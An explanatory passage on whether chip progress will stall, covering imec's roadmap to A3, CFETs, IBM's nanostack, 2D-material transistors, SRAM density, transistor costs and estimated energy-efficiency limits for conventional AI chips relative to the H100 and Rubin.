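Shorter cells also need thinner wires. Imec expects the metal pitch to fall from 22 nanometres to between 12 and 16, and copper wires at that pitch have very high resistance. It plans to replace copper with ruthenium in the lowest layer, starting between A14 and A10. *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) reports that imec has built two layers of ruthenium wiring at a 16-nanometre pitch, with more than 80% of it working.

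A pitch of 16 nanometres may also be the finest that the newest lithography machines can print in one exposure. These "High-NA" machines, from the Dutch company ASML, collect light over a wider angle than the current ones, which lets them print details of 8 nanometres instead of 13. To reach A3, chipmakers might need another generation of machines, which so far exists only on roadmaps.

### How to make a cell shorter

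A CMOS cell contains n-type transistors, in which electrons carry the current, and p-type transistors, in which holes (the gaps left by missing electrons) carry it. Today's chips place the two types side by side, so the cell has to be tall enough for both, the gap between them and the wires that supply their power. The roadmap is to reduce the height that each of these adds, one after another.

Gate-all-around transistors, the first step, are already on the market. Each has a stack of silicon sheets about 5 nanometres thick and 20 to 40 nanometres wide. Intel stacks four sheets and TSMC three. The stack carries more current than a single sheet could in the same area, and designers can choose wide sheets for speed or narrow ones for low power. For A10, imec plans to add insulating walls between some neighbouring transistors so they can sit closer together.

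The next step moves the power supply to the back of the chip. In a conventional chip, electricity enters from the top and may pass through 15 or more layers of wiring before it reaches a transistor. Some power is lost on the way, and the supply wires take up space that signal wires could use. With backside power delivery, the manufacturer thins the wafer from behind and brings the power in from there, which leaves more room for the wires on the front and allows shorter cells. Intel and TSMC have both developed versions, and imec expects some of the signal wiring to move to the back as well from A14 onward.

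The next design is the CFET, which stacks the n-type and p-type transistors, with either one on top, so the gap between them no longer adds to the height of the cell. Each transistor still needs its own connections, and the wires to the lower one have to get past the upper one, so stacking does not automatically double the density. Intel found in experiments that logic circuits shrink by 30 to 50%, according to Always Be Curious.

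Manufacturers could build CFETs in two ways. In the monolithic version, they make both transistors from a single tall stack of layers. In the sequential version, they finish the lower transistor, bond a second layer of silicon on top and build the upper transistor in that. Both are difficult because some steps in making the upper transistor are hot enough to damage the lower one. More Than Moore describes an IBM test in which a conventional process raised the threshold voltage from 0.35 to 0.55 volts and increased gate leakage about a hundredfold.

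Imec considers the monolithic version the faster route to production, because the sequential one requires flipping the wafer twice, which distorts it and makes it harder to align precisely. In September 2026, imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* reported a better way of connecting the lower transistor from behind. The share of lower transistors that worked rose from 45% to 85%, and they carried five times as much current. TSMC has gone further towards a real circuit by showing a ring oscillator with about 1,000 transistors, according to TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026). A ring oscillator is a loop of NOT gates that engineers use to measure speed. Both results are a long way from a chip with billions of CFETs.

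Even a working CFET might not make chips much faster. Imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* reports simulations of a 15-stage ring oscillator with the cell sizes planned for A7, A5 and A3. Smaller cells have narrower sheets, which carry less current, so the circuit slows down without further changes. With less stray capacitance, the A7 version ran about as fast as an N2 circuit. The A5 version also needed insulating walls and a differently shaped gate, and A3 needed channels cut along different directions in the silicon crystal, which can raise the current by up to 20%. These changes were meant to keep the speed constant while limiting the rise in heat per unit of area. Under Dennard scaling, shrinking alone made chips faster without raising the heat per unit of area.

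### IBM's "0.7 nm" chip

In June 2026, IBM announced a sequential CFET called nanostack. The upper transistor sits slightly to one side of the lower one, so wires can reach both directly. Since the two layers start as separate pieces of silicon, IBM can also cut each crystal in the direction that suits its type of transistor. IBM (2026) says the technology fits nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, about twice as many as its 2 nm process from 2021. The company projects up to 50% more performance or 70% greater energy efficiency.

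More Than Moore calculated that the unit of area falls from 6,045 square nanometres in IBM's 2 nm process to 2,958, a reduction of 51%. IBM's headline figure for an area the size of a fingernail, about 150 square millimetres, works out to 667 million transistors per square millimetre. The usual industry formula, which assumes a typical mix of cells, gives only 382 to 548 million. Even the lower figure is well above the 236 million of TSMC's N2.

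IBM has better evidence for the individual parts of its design than for a complete chip. It demonstrated the bonding, the two crystal directions and a NOT gate that switched as expected. The transistors needed 68 to 70 millivolts per tenfold change in current, which is very good for a device so far from production. But the performance figures are projections, and IBM hasn't reported how many transistors work on a typical wafer. When More Than Moore asked whether it could test the two layers before joining them, IBM said it hadn't really tried. Design software will also have to handle heat and mechanical stress inside a single cell.

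IBM sees a path to producing nanostack chips in as little as five years. But it doesn't manufacture such chips in volume itself, and Anton Shilov of Tom's Hardware says its processes are closer to a package of patents and know-how than to something ready for a factory to use. The Japanese company Rapidus licensed the 2 nm process that IBM announced in 2021 and plans to ramp up production through 2027. If nanostack took as long, it would arrive in about 2032. TechInsights' *IBM's NanoStack Transformational or just another CFET* suggests that nanostack could make two decades of research on monolithic CFETs obsolete, which would be a setback for imec and the manufacturers that have concentrated on them.

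### Channels a few atoms thick

Imec expects to replace the silicon sheets in CFETs for A2, around 2041, with materials such as molybdenum disulfide, which stay effective at thicknesses where silicon doesn't. Laboratories have made individual transistors from these materials for years. In June 2026, ASML, TSMC and imec used standard production tools to make both n-type and p-type versions on one 300-millimetre wafer, the size that factories use (James, 2026, *Post-silicon era gets closer*).

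Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route* (2026) describes transistors with a gate pitch of 50 nanometres and channels as short as 28 nanometres. Ninety-four percent of them worked, meaning that they carried at least 100,000 times as much current when on as when off. The p-type transistors, long the weaker kind, came close to the best laboratory devices.

This is progress in manufacturing, but the transistors are no smaller than silicon ones. Intel already sells chips with the same gate pitch, and their 28-nanometre channels are much longer than the lengths at which tunnelling becomes a problem for silicon. The matched pairs of n-type and p-type transistors were also 650 nanometres wide, compared with 20 to 40 for today's silicon sheets. 94% is a good result for a research wafer but far too low for a processor with billions of transistors.

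Wong and colleagues list several other unsolved problems. Growing a good film can take temperatures above 800 °C, so researchers usually grow it elsewhere and transfer it to the wafer, which can damage the film (the June transistors relied on transfer too). Metal contacts have too much resistance at the low voltages that products use. Researchers still have no reliable way to add dopants. In TSMC's 2025 experiments, the transistors needed well over 60 millivolts for each tenfold change in current, so they didn't yet have the sharp switching that makes these materials attractive.

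### What factories make now

TSMC has made chips in volume on N2, its 2 nm process, since late 2025. Intel sells processors made on its 18A process, and Samsung has a phone processor made on its own 2 nm process. All three processes use gate-all-around transistors.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) gives the gain from each step in TSMC's schedule. A16, which adds backside power, reaches volume production in 2027, a year later than planned, and fits 7 to 10% more transistors per unit of area than an improved version of N2. A14 follows in 2028. Compared with N2, it is 20% denser overall and either runs 10 to 15% faster or uses 25 to 30% less power. A13, due in 2029, is a version of A14 that takes up 6% less area, and A12 adds backside power for data-centre chips in the same year. TSMC plans to make all of these without High-NA machines, which its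 deputy co-chief operating officer, Kevin Zhang, called "very, very expensive". Intel intends to use them for its next node.

New chip generations used to arrive every two years but now usually arrive about every three, with small improvements in between. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that developing a generation like A14 and bringing it to high-volume production takes five to seven years, according to TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026). A new kind of transistor that isn't in serious development today is therefore unlikely to reach customers before the early 2030s.

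Carmakers get each chip generation later because car chips have to pass stricter reliability tests. TSMC (2026) says that N3A, the automotive version of N3, enters production in 2026, three years after N3, with more than 10 products planned. N2A, the automotive version of N2, should complete its automotive qualification in 2028 and run 15 to 20% faster than N3A at the same power. So cars should get at least one more improvement even if transistors stop shrinking now.

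### Memory cells have nearly stopped shrinking

Much of a modern processor is SRAM, the fast memory that keeps data next to the circuits that use it. A standard SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors, and it is already packed so tightly that the techniques for shortening logic cells do much less to shrink it.

More Than Moore lists the current leaders:

| Process | Area of one cell (µm²) | Megabits per mm² |
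| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC N3 (design by Synopsys) | 0.0213 | 38.0 |
| Intel 18A | 0.0210 | 38.1 |
| Samsung SF3/SF2 | 0.0199 | 29.0 |
| TSMC N2 | 0.0175 | 38.1 |
| IBM nanostack (research) | 0.011 | 54.5–59.1 (estimate) |

TSMC's memory cell shrank by 18% between its N3 and N2 processes, but the densest memory on each holds about 38 megabits per square millimetre. A memory also needs circuits to read and write the cells, so smaller cells don't automatically make it denser. IBM reports a 40% improvement for nanostack, and IBM Research says the industry hasn't seen a jump that large in over a decade.

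The stall reduces the benefit of making logic denser. If half of a chip is logic and the other half is memory and analog circuits that don't shrink, doubling the density of the logic reduces the chip's area by only a quarter. TSMC's figures for A14 are more encouraging. It counts a typical chip as 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog, and promises 1.2 times the density for the whole chip and 1.23 times for logic alone. If both figures are right, the SRAM and analog half becomes about 1.17 times as dense.

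### Transistors may not get cheaper

Chip area gets more expensive with each generation, so each transistor does too unless density rises enough to offset this. TSMC's density figures show that a finished A14 wafer can cost 20% more than an N2 wafer before each transistor becomes more expensive. The margin is about 6% for A13 over A14, and 7 to 10% for A16 over the improved N2.

The longer roadmap also leaves little room for transistors to get cheaper. If the price of a wafer stayed constant until 2038, imec's planned dimensions would reduce the cost of logic by about 9% a year, compared with 29% at Moore's pace. But wafer prices will probably rise, because each generation needs more steps and more expensive machines. Wong and colleagues write that improvements in scaling, power consumption and chip cost have "slowed to a crawl", and PC Gamer calls rising cost the strongest argument that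 Moore's law is over. Neither source gives a cost per transistor for N2, and manufacturers don't publish one, so it's hard to tell whether that cost is still falling slowly or has begun to rise.

Customers are still buying chips, and Wong and colleagues describe the largest boom the industry has ever had, with manufacturers unable to build capacity fast enough. A data-centre owner may be willing to pay more per transistor for a chip that uses less electricity, but a carmaker with a fixed budget for the car's computer has less reason to.

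### Earlier predictions of the end

The 2015 edition of the industry's shared roadmap wrongly forecast that shrinking transistors would become uneconomic by 2021. TSMC's densest logic went from 138 million transistors per square millimetre in N5, which entered production in 2020, to 236 million in N2, and customers paid for both generations that followed N5.

Robert Colwell, a former chief architect at Intel, expected Moore's law to end between 2020 and 2022. His date looks good if the law requires density to double every two years, but he was wrong if it only requires density to keep rising. From N5 to N2, density increased by a factor of 1.7 in about five years, while doubling every two years would have increased it by a factor of 5.7. At the actual rate, density doubles about every six and a half years, close to the seven years that imec's roadmap implies for the period up to 2038.

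The 2022 edition of the shared roadmap's successor forecast that dimensions would stop shrinking around 2028. It's too early to judge the forecast fully, but it looks roughly right for gate pitch, which imec now expects to stop shrinking at 42 nanometres in about 2030. It would be wrong as a forecast of density, which can keep rising as cells get shorter.

Optimistic forecasts have been no more accurate. In 2020, imec predicted that density would roughly follow Moore's law for another eight to ten years, but density fell behind almost immediately. More Than Moore notes that no manufacturer has yet matched the best-case density of the 2 nm process IBM announced in 2021. Bits&Chips' *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age* describes an earlier imec roadmap that put the A2 node in 2036. The current roadmap puts it around 2041.

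In the latest delay, imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said in November 2026 that CFETs wouldn't be commercially ready until the A5 generation in 2036, according to 凤凰网's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026). Six months earlier, imec had named A7 in 2033 as the likely starting point. The delay may not affect A7 much, because manufacturers could keep using gate-all-around transistors for one more generation. But A5 and A3 depend on CFETs, and no company has announced a date for mass production. The doubling every seven years is therefore better read as the industry's target than as a cautious forecast.

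## How much more efficient can conventional chips still become?

The argument's second premise is that computing per watt and per dollar stops improving once transistors stop shrinking, but efficiency also depends on the supply voltage, the wires, and how many transistors switch for each operation. The most careful estimate is that improving all four together could make chips at most about 200 times as efficient as the H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip in 2023. Newer chips have achieved only a small part of that gain, but most of the rest requires improvements that the industry's roadmap doesn't include.

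### The energy of one operation

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the least energy a conventional digital chip could use for one operation on four-bit numbers. They chose four bits because neural networks can often work at that precision and because it gives an optimistic limit. In their model, the energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

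E = Q · N + C · L · N · V²

Q is the heat released by one switch and N is the number of switches per operation. C is the capacitance of the wire per metre, L is the average length of each wire, and V is the supply voltage. They assumed one charged wire per switch, so N appears in both terms. Each quantity has a range:

| Quantity | Range | Middle (geometric) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q, energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
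| N, switches (and wires) per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| C, capacitance of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F/m |
| L, length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

To estimate Q, they multiplied Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit by 10 to 100 to make the switch reliable. They slightly widened the range from earlier analyses, which had put the minimum for reliable switching between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

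The range for N comes from a circuit that multiplies two four-bit numbers. It needs 16 AND gates and 12 small adders, or 368 transistors, which a good designer might reduce to about 300. Only about a tenth of the transistors on a chip typically switch in each clock cycle, so the low end is 30. The high end of 3,000 assumes that all 300 switch and multiplies by ten to account for control circuits. The H100 has roughly that much overhead. It has 80 billion transistors, or 148,000 for each FP16 operation it performs per clock cycle. If a third of them serve FP16 arithmetic, that is about 49,000 per operation, ten times the 4,800 or so in a bare 16-bit multiplier.

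Wire capacitance has stayed at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre since at least 2007, and the industry's 2022 roadmap projected no change for another 15 years. A better insulator around the wires could lower it by a factor of four at most. Ho and colleagues still allowed for a tenfold reduction, to be optimistic.

They estimated that the H100 charges about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, five times the gate pitch of a modern process. They assumed that this ratio would hold as chips shrink, so the roadmap's gate pitch of 38 nanometres for 2037 gives 190 nanometres of wire per transistor. For the low end, they assumed a gate pitch of 2.5 nanometres, for a transistor whose gate is about as wide as the repeating unit of a silicon crystal.

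The upper voltage, 0.6 volts, is also a roadmap forecast. The lower voltage is a compromise between the theoretical floor of 36 millivolts, which they thought unrealistic for a working chip, and the roughly 0.2 volts at which simulated circuits use the least energy.

The estimate leaves out leakage because FinFETs leak so little. A chip with 80 billion transistors would leak about 520 watts if it used older flat transistors, but only about a hundredth of a watt with FinFETs.

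### From the ranges to a factor of 200

If every input is at the middle of its range, switching uses 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 300, or about 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. The wires use 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ × 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ × 300 × 0.06, or about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. The total is 1.07 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, or 9.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

Counting only the energy used for switching, chips could perform between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule. For the wires, the paper prints a range of 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸, but its parameters give 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The printed upper figure is probably a misprint, since the paper's discussion of leakage uses 10¹⁹. This shouldn't affect the final estimate, which comes from the parameters.

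Ho and colleagues got that estimate by drawing random values for all the parameters many times and computing the result each time, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. They drew each value log-uniformly, so that a capacitance between 2 and 4 × 10⁻¹¹, for instance, was as likely as one between 4 and 8 × 10⁻¹¹. They didn't know how capacitance, wire length and voltage depend on one another, so they also gave the parameters correlations of random strength and direction, which widened the spread of results. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five.

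This mean is only half the figure at the middle of the ranges, because a high value for one energy term adds more to the total than a low value saves. Suppose switching and wires each use one unit of energy, for a total of 2. If the wires instead use a tenth as much, the total falls to 1.1, but if they use ten times as much, it rises to 11. The geometric mean of 1.1 and 11 is about 3.5, well above 2, and higher average energy means fewer operations per joule.

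The H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FP16 operations per second at 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² per joule. To compare this with a four-bit limit, Ho and colleagues assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, as the number of steps does in long multiplication, where every digit of one number multiplies every digit of the other. A 16-bit operation then uses 16 times as much energy as a four-bit one, so the limit is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

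If energy rose in proportion to the number of bits rather than to its square, the same four-bit limit would be about 840 times the H100 at FP16, instead of 207. The 207 figure is easy to misuse because the underlying limit counts four-bit operations. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule as its physical limit, which is right only for four-bit computation.

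### How much of the room newer chips have used

NVIDIA's newest AI chip, Rubin, went into full production in 2026. NVIDIA rates it at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at FP16, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ at FP8 and 35 × 10¹⁵ at FP4. The headline figure of 50 × 10¹⁵ for FP4 is a "sparse" rating, which counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. NVIDIA originally announced a power of 1.8 kilowatts, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* describes a reported increase to 2.3 kilowatts. The ranges below cover both power figures, and the last column applies the squaring rule at each precision.

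| Precision | H100, operations per joule | Rubin, operations per joule | Gain | Room left for Rubin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP16 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.7–2.2 × 10¹² | 1.2–1.6 times | 130–170 times |
| FP8 | 2.8 × 10¹² | 7.6–9.7 × 10¹² | 2.7–3.4 times | 120–155 times |
| FP4 | not supported | 1.5–1.9 × 10¹³ | – | 240–310 times |

At FP16, four years of progress have improved efficiency by a factor of at most 1.6 out of the 207. In doublings, Rubin's gain is between 0.3 and 0.7 out of 7.7. At FP8, its gain is about one and a half doublings.

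The FP8 gain agrees with an outside calculation. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found FP8 computing per watt rose by 47% from the H100's generation to the next one, Blackwell, and by 83% from Blackwell to Rubin. The combined gain is a factor of 2.7, which matches the gain calculated with the higher power figure. NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubins also give 7 × 10¹² FP8 operations per joule.

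Rubin improved much more at FP8 than at FP16 because NVIDIA designed it for low precision. It runs FP8 more than four times as fast as FP16. But it runs FP4 only twice as fast as FP8, although the squaring rule would allow four times. Moving data and controlling the circuits use energy that doesn't fall with the square of the number of bits, so FP4 has the most room left for improvement.

If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.8 years, the recent pace for FP8, the remaining 155-fold improvement would take about 20 years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found a faster long-run trend, at which it would take 15 years. Both figures assume a constant pace, but the remaining improvements may be much harder than the recent ones.

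NVIDIA advertises far larger gains. Its *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* reports that Blackwell delivers up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of the H100's generation, and Rubin up to 10 times that of Blackwell. Together, these would be a 500-fold gain, more than twice the room for improvement that Ho and colleagues found. But NVIDIA measures how much text a particular language model produces per unit of energy. Lower precision, faster memory and faster links between chips all raise that number, and so does choosing a task on which the older chip spends most of its time waiting for data. The energy used per operation at a fixed precision has fallen far less.

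### What the remaining room would require

Ho and colleagues give a range for each wire parameter, and the pessimistic end of each range is a roadmap forecast: unchanged capacitance, 190 nanometres of wire and 0.6 volts. If the industry reaches those values by 2037, from today's 240 nanometres and 0.7 volts, the energy to charge each wire falls by a factor of only (240/190) × (0.7/0.6)² ≈ 1.7. The roadmap imec published in 2026 implies wires at least as long, since it forecasts a gate pitch of 39 nanometres in 2038.

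With these wires and the middle value of 300 switches per operation, the limit would be about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ four-bit operations per joule. That is 11 times the H100's efficiency, and Rubin is already within a factor of 6 to 16 of that limit, depending on the precision. Most of the remaining gain would have to come from designs that charge fewer wires per operation. A reasonable guess is therefore that conventional chips could become about ten times more efficient without a breakthrough in voltage or wiring, though a factor of 200 is closer to what physics permits.

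The roadmap's improvements would also leave transistors far from the assumed limit. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* that a state-of-the-art gate-all-around transistor uses 30 to 50 attojoules per switch (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules). The middle of Ho and colleagues' range is 0.17 attojoules, around 200 times less. Lowering the voltage to 0.24 volts wouldn't close this gap, because the simulated transistor has a gate capacitance of 64 × 10⁻¹⁸ farads and would still use 3.8 attojoules. Its capacitance would also have to fall by a factor of about 22, which is hard to imagine while the gate pitch shrinks by only a fifth.

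Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that a reliable switch needs at least about 0.4 attojoules in practice, which is within Ho and colleagues' range. They want each operation on future AI chips to use between 1 and 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 1,000 attojoules), but doubt that better switches alone can achieve this. To multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, a digital circuit switches thousands of times and needs 100 to 5,000 femtojoules for the logic alone. Wires account for up to half of a chip's energy, and if they use half, transistors that used no energy would only double the chip's efficiency.

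Very low voltages also make transistors switch more slowly. A chip at 0.24 volts might do many more operations per joule but far fewer per second, so its owner would need more chips to reach the same speed. Ho and colleagues' figures suggest that few data centres would accept this trade. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, while five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. A buyer who halves the electricity bill by running the chip at half speed saves $1,500 but has to buy a second $30,000 chip to make up the lost speed. The trade becomes attractive only if hardware gets much cheaper relative to power, or if power is scarce.

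Ignoring leakage is also risky because part of Ho and colleagues' range is below about 0.2 volts, where leakage starts to cancel the savings. They list a proper treatment of leakage at low voltage as future work. Accounting for it would probably lower the top of their distribution more than the middle.

Some recent estimates leave much less room. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) write in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* that conventional chips are approaching an energy floor of around 100 femtojoules per operation, and cite Ho and colleagues as one source. But Ho and colleagues estimate 0.2 femtojoules for a four-bit operation and 3.4 for a 16-bit one. A floor of 100 femtojoules can't apply at four bits, because Rubin's rated performance already implies 50 to 70. At 16 bits, it would allow chips to become about seven times as efficient as the H100, which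 happens to be close to the estimate with roadmap wires.

According to Mamaluy and colleagues, the US Department of Energy's roadmap sets targets of a 100-fold improvement in the energy efficiency of microelectronics within a decade and a 1,000-fold improvement within two. The second target is about one standard deviation above Ho and colleagues' estimate, so by that estimate conventional chips are unlikely to reach it.

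### A predicted plateau around 2030

Another approach is to extrapolate from chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, published in 2022, used data on 1,948 graphics processors, or GPUs, released between 2006 and 2021. The researchers found that two variables explained 95% of the variation in FP32 performance: the number of cores, which are the small processors that work in parallel on a GPU, and the "process size" in nanometres. The fitted equation is

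log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 · log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 · log₁₀(process size)

Doubling the number of cores raises performance by 89%, while halving the process size with the same number of cores raises it by 32%. Cores were doubling every 2.7 years and process size was halving every 4.8, so about four-fifths of the yearly performance growth came from adding cores. Smaller transistors mattered mainly because they made room for more cores.

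The researchers then imposed two limits. First, process size stops falling somewhere above about 0.7 nanometres, with a median of 1.5. Designers can still add cores after that by building each one from fewer transistors, but the second limit comes when the cores become too simple to work well. The GPU with the fewest transistors per core in the data had 600,000, and the lowest figure for a GPU used in large machine-learning experiments was about 2.5 million. In 1,000 simulations, the median dates for reaching the two limits were 2030 and 2033. Progress stopped between 2027 and 2035, with the best chips at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FP32 FLOP/s.

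The model's dates depend on node names, since "process size" is simply the number in the name. Epoch AI acknowledged that it seemed to be a made-up term, but found that it closely tracked the transistor's smallest real dimension in past data. The names are a poor guide to future dimensions, however. The 0.7-nanometre limit comes from the width of the fin in a laboratory transistor, whereas imec's A7 node, also nominally 0.7 nanometres, has a gate pitch of 42 nanometres. In the mid-2030s, the industry plans to use names below the supposed limit for chips whose real dimensions are far above it. The model can therefore predict a stop at a node where no physical limit has been reached. It also relies on real dimensions shrinking as fast as the names until then, which they have not been doing.

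The model also leaves out stacking. If manufacturers put several layers of transistors on top of one another, the number of cores could keep growing after 2033 without the cores getting simpler. The model accounts for heat only indirectly, through some of the published size limits that the researchers consulted.

The model's basic equation still works. According to NVIDIA, Rubin has 224 multiprocessors. If each contains 128 cores, as in earlier designs, the chip has 28,672 cores. With a process size of 3 nanometres, the equation gives 9.4 × 10¹³ FP32 FLOP/s. The real figure is 38% higher, at 1.3 × 10¹⁴, which is a good result for an equation fitted to chips from 2021 and earlier.

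The plateau is harder to test. Chips began to reach the bottom of the predicted range years ago. Epoch AI's hardware data list the Chinese Biren BR100 at 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FP32 FLOP/s in 2022 and AMD's MI300X at 1.6 × 10¹⁴ in 2023, but no chip near the top of the range. NVIDIA's FP32 performance has only doubled in the four years from the H100 to Rubin. That is slower than the doubling every 2.7 years that Epoch AI found for top GPUs, so it could look like an early sign of the plateau.

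It is more likely a design choice. Since 2017, NVIDIA has added tensor cores, which are circuits that do only the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, and the model leaves them out. FP16 performance on tensor cores rose fourfold between the H100 and Rubin. Even at FP32, Rubin can reach 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in matrix calculations, three times its general-purpose speed, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. The model predicts that designers will eventually use fewer transistors per core, but Rubin has about 12 million per ordinary core, so they are not yet doing this and are using the transistors elsewhere. FP32 speed on general-purpose cores could flatten by 2030, but it would be a poor measure of how fast a chip runs a neural network.

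### Twenty times the density

Veedrac (2021) gave a more optimistic estimate in *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, which argued against the view that hardware was about to stall. NVIDIA's chips then had about 50 million transistors per square millimetre, and the industry's roadmap implied about a billion by around 2028, a factor of 20. That gain is for a flat chip, and a stack of 100 layers would multiply it by up to another 100. Epoch AI understates this potential when it summarises the essay as predicting a 20- to 100-fold gain, depending on whether stacking works.

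Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two dies (pieces of silicon) of about 800 square millimetres each, or about 210 million per square millimetre. GPUs have therefore become 4 times as dense since the essay and would have to become another 5 times as dense to reach a billion transistors per square millimetre. They won't reach that density by 2028. If logic becomes 3.2 times as dense between N2 and A3, as imec plans, even the densest logic will have only about 760 million transistors per square millimetre in 2038.

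Veedrac reviewed the forecast in *The pace of progress, 4 years later* and found a "stark lack of progress" in density. The densest chips had improved by only about 35%, and the roadmap had delayed one of its key dimensions from 2028 to 2033. Veedrac also admitted underestimating the stall in SRAM. But AI chip performance had risen so fast that the effect of density was "lost in the noise". Operations per joule had grown about 2.9 times at equal precision, according to an estimate Veedrac got from the AI model Claude. One reader of the original essay had given a 65% chance of a tenfold gain by 2028 and a 10% chance of a hundredfold one. The tenfold gain still looks possible.

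Greater density alone doesn't make a chip more efficient, because 20 times as many transistors produce 20 times the heat unless each switch uses less energy. Veedrac thought channels of liquid inside the chip could carry the heat away. That may be right for a data centre, but a car would still have to supply the electricity. For a computer with a fixed power budget, Ho and colleagues' limit on operations per joule matters much more than the density estimates.

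### What the estimates leave out

Ho and colleagues' limit applies only to digital chips that represent data with electric charge, keep memory separate from logic, and turn the energy of each switch into heat instead of recovering it. It doesn't cover analog circuits, links that use light, computing inside the memory, reversible logic, or engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes. It also may not cover the atom-thin sheets that imec plans to use from about 2041. Any of these could in principle beat the limit. Epoch AI's model likewise covers only the current kind of GPU.

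Neither estimate includes gains from better software. A program that needs half as many operations for the same result uses half the energy on the same chip.

Ho and colleagues' limit looks too generous, mainly because it leaves out the energy needed to fetch data from main memory. They based their wire lengths on the arithmetic unit, but main memory is on separate chips, much farther away. By their figures, reading one bit from there takes about 5 picojoules (5,000 femtojoules), so reading a 16-bit number takes about 80 picojoules. With that energy, an H100 could do about 110 FP16 operations, and a chip at the estimated limit could do more than 23,000. Unless memory also becomes far more efficient, such a chip would have to use each number thousands of times after fetching it, or most of its energy would go into moving data.

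## What could raise computing power once transistors stop shrinking?

AI chips have become thousands of times faster since 2012, and smaller transistors directly account for only about a factor of three. Progress therefore wouldn't stop as soon as shrinking did. But the changes behind most of the gain are hard to repeat, and the possible replacements range from products already on sale to ideas that exist only in computer simulations.

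### The last thousandfold gain

NVIDIA's K20X, a GPU from 2012, performed about 4 trillion operations per second in inference, and the H100 performs about 4,000 trillion. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, split this gain into four factors in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). He extended the analysis to the Blackwell B200, which performs 20,000 trillion, in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024).

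| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies instead of one | – | 2 |
| All factors multiplied | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Without any improvement in manufacturing, the H100 would still be 400 times as fast as the K20X. Manufacturing contributed 1.3 of the 10 doublings in speed between the two chips. Although the change in node names from 28 nanometres to 4 suggests a sevenfold improvement, Dally (2026) pointed out in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* that the spacing between metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three.

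This split probably understates how much shrinking transistors contributed. Dally measured the manufacturing process's contribution by performance per watt, but smaller transistors also made room for more arithmetic units. A designer limited to the transistors of 2012 would have needed a much larger and more expensive piece of silicon to use all the other ideas. From the K20X to the B200, speed rose about 5,000-fold but operations per joule rose only 1,250-fold, so one GPU's power consumption roughly quadrupled.

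Several of these sources work only once, or nearly so. Going from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit ones took three halvings, and only two more are possible before reaching a single bit. For the last halving, NVIDIA's engineers had to find ways to limit rounding errors. Suppose that most of a network's weights (its internal numbers) lie between −0.2 and 0.2, but a few reach 0.8 in either direction. A 4-bit format has 16 values, and spreading them over the whole range puts them about 0.1 apart. If the format cuts off everything beyond 0.2, the spacing falls to about 0.025, and only the few outliers are badly wrong. According to Dally, choosing the cut-off well is worth almost two bits. NVIDIA's format also gives every 16 numbers their own 8-bit scale factor, so each "4-bit" number takes up 4.5 bits on average.

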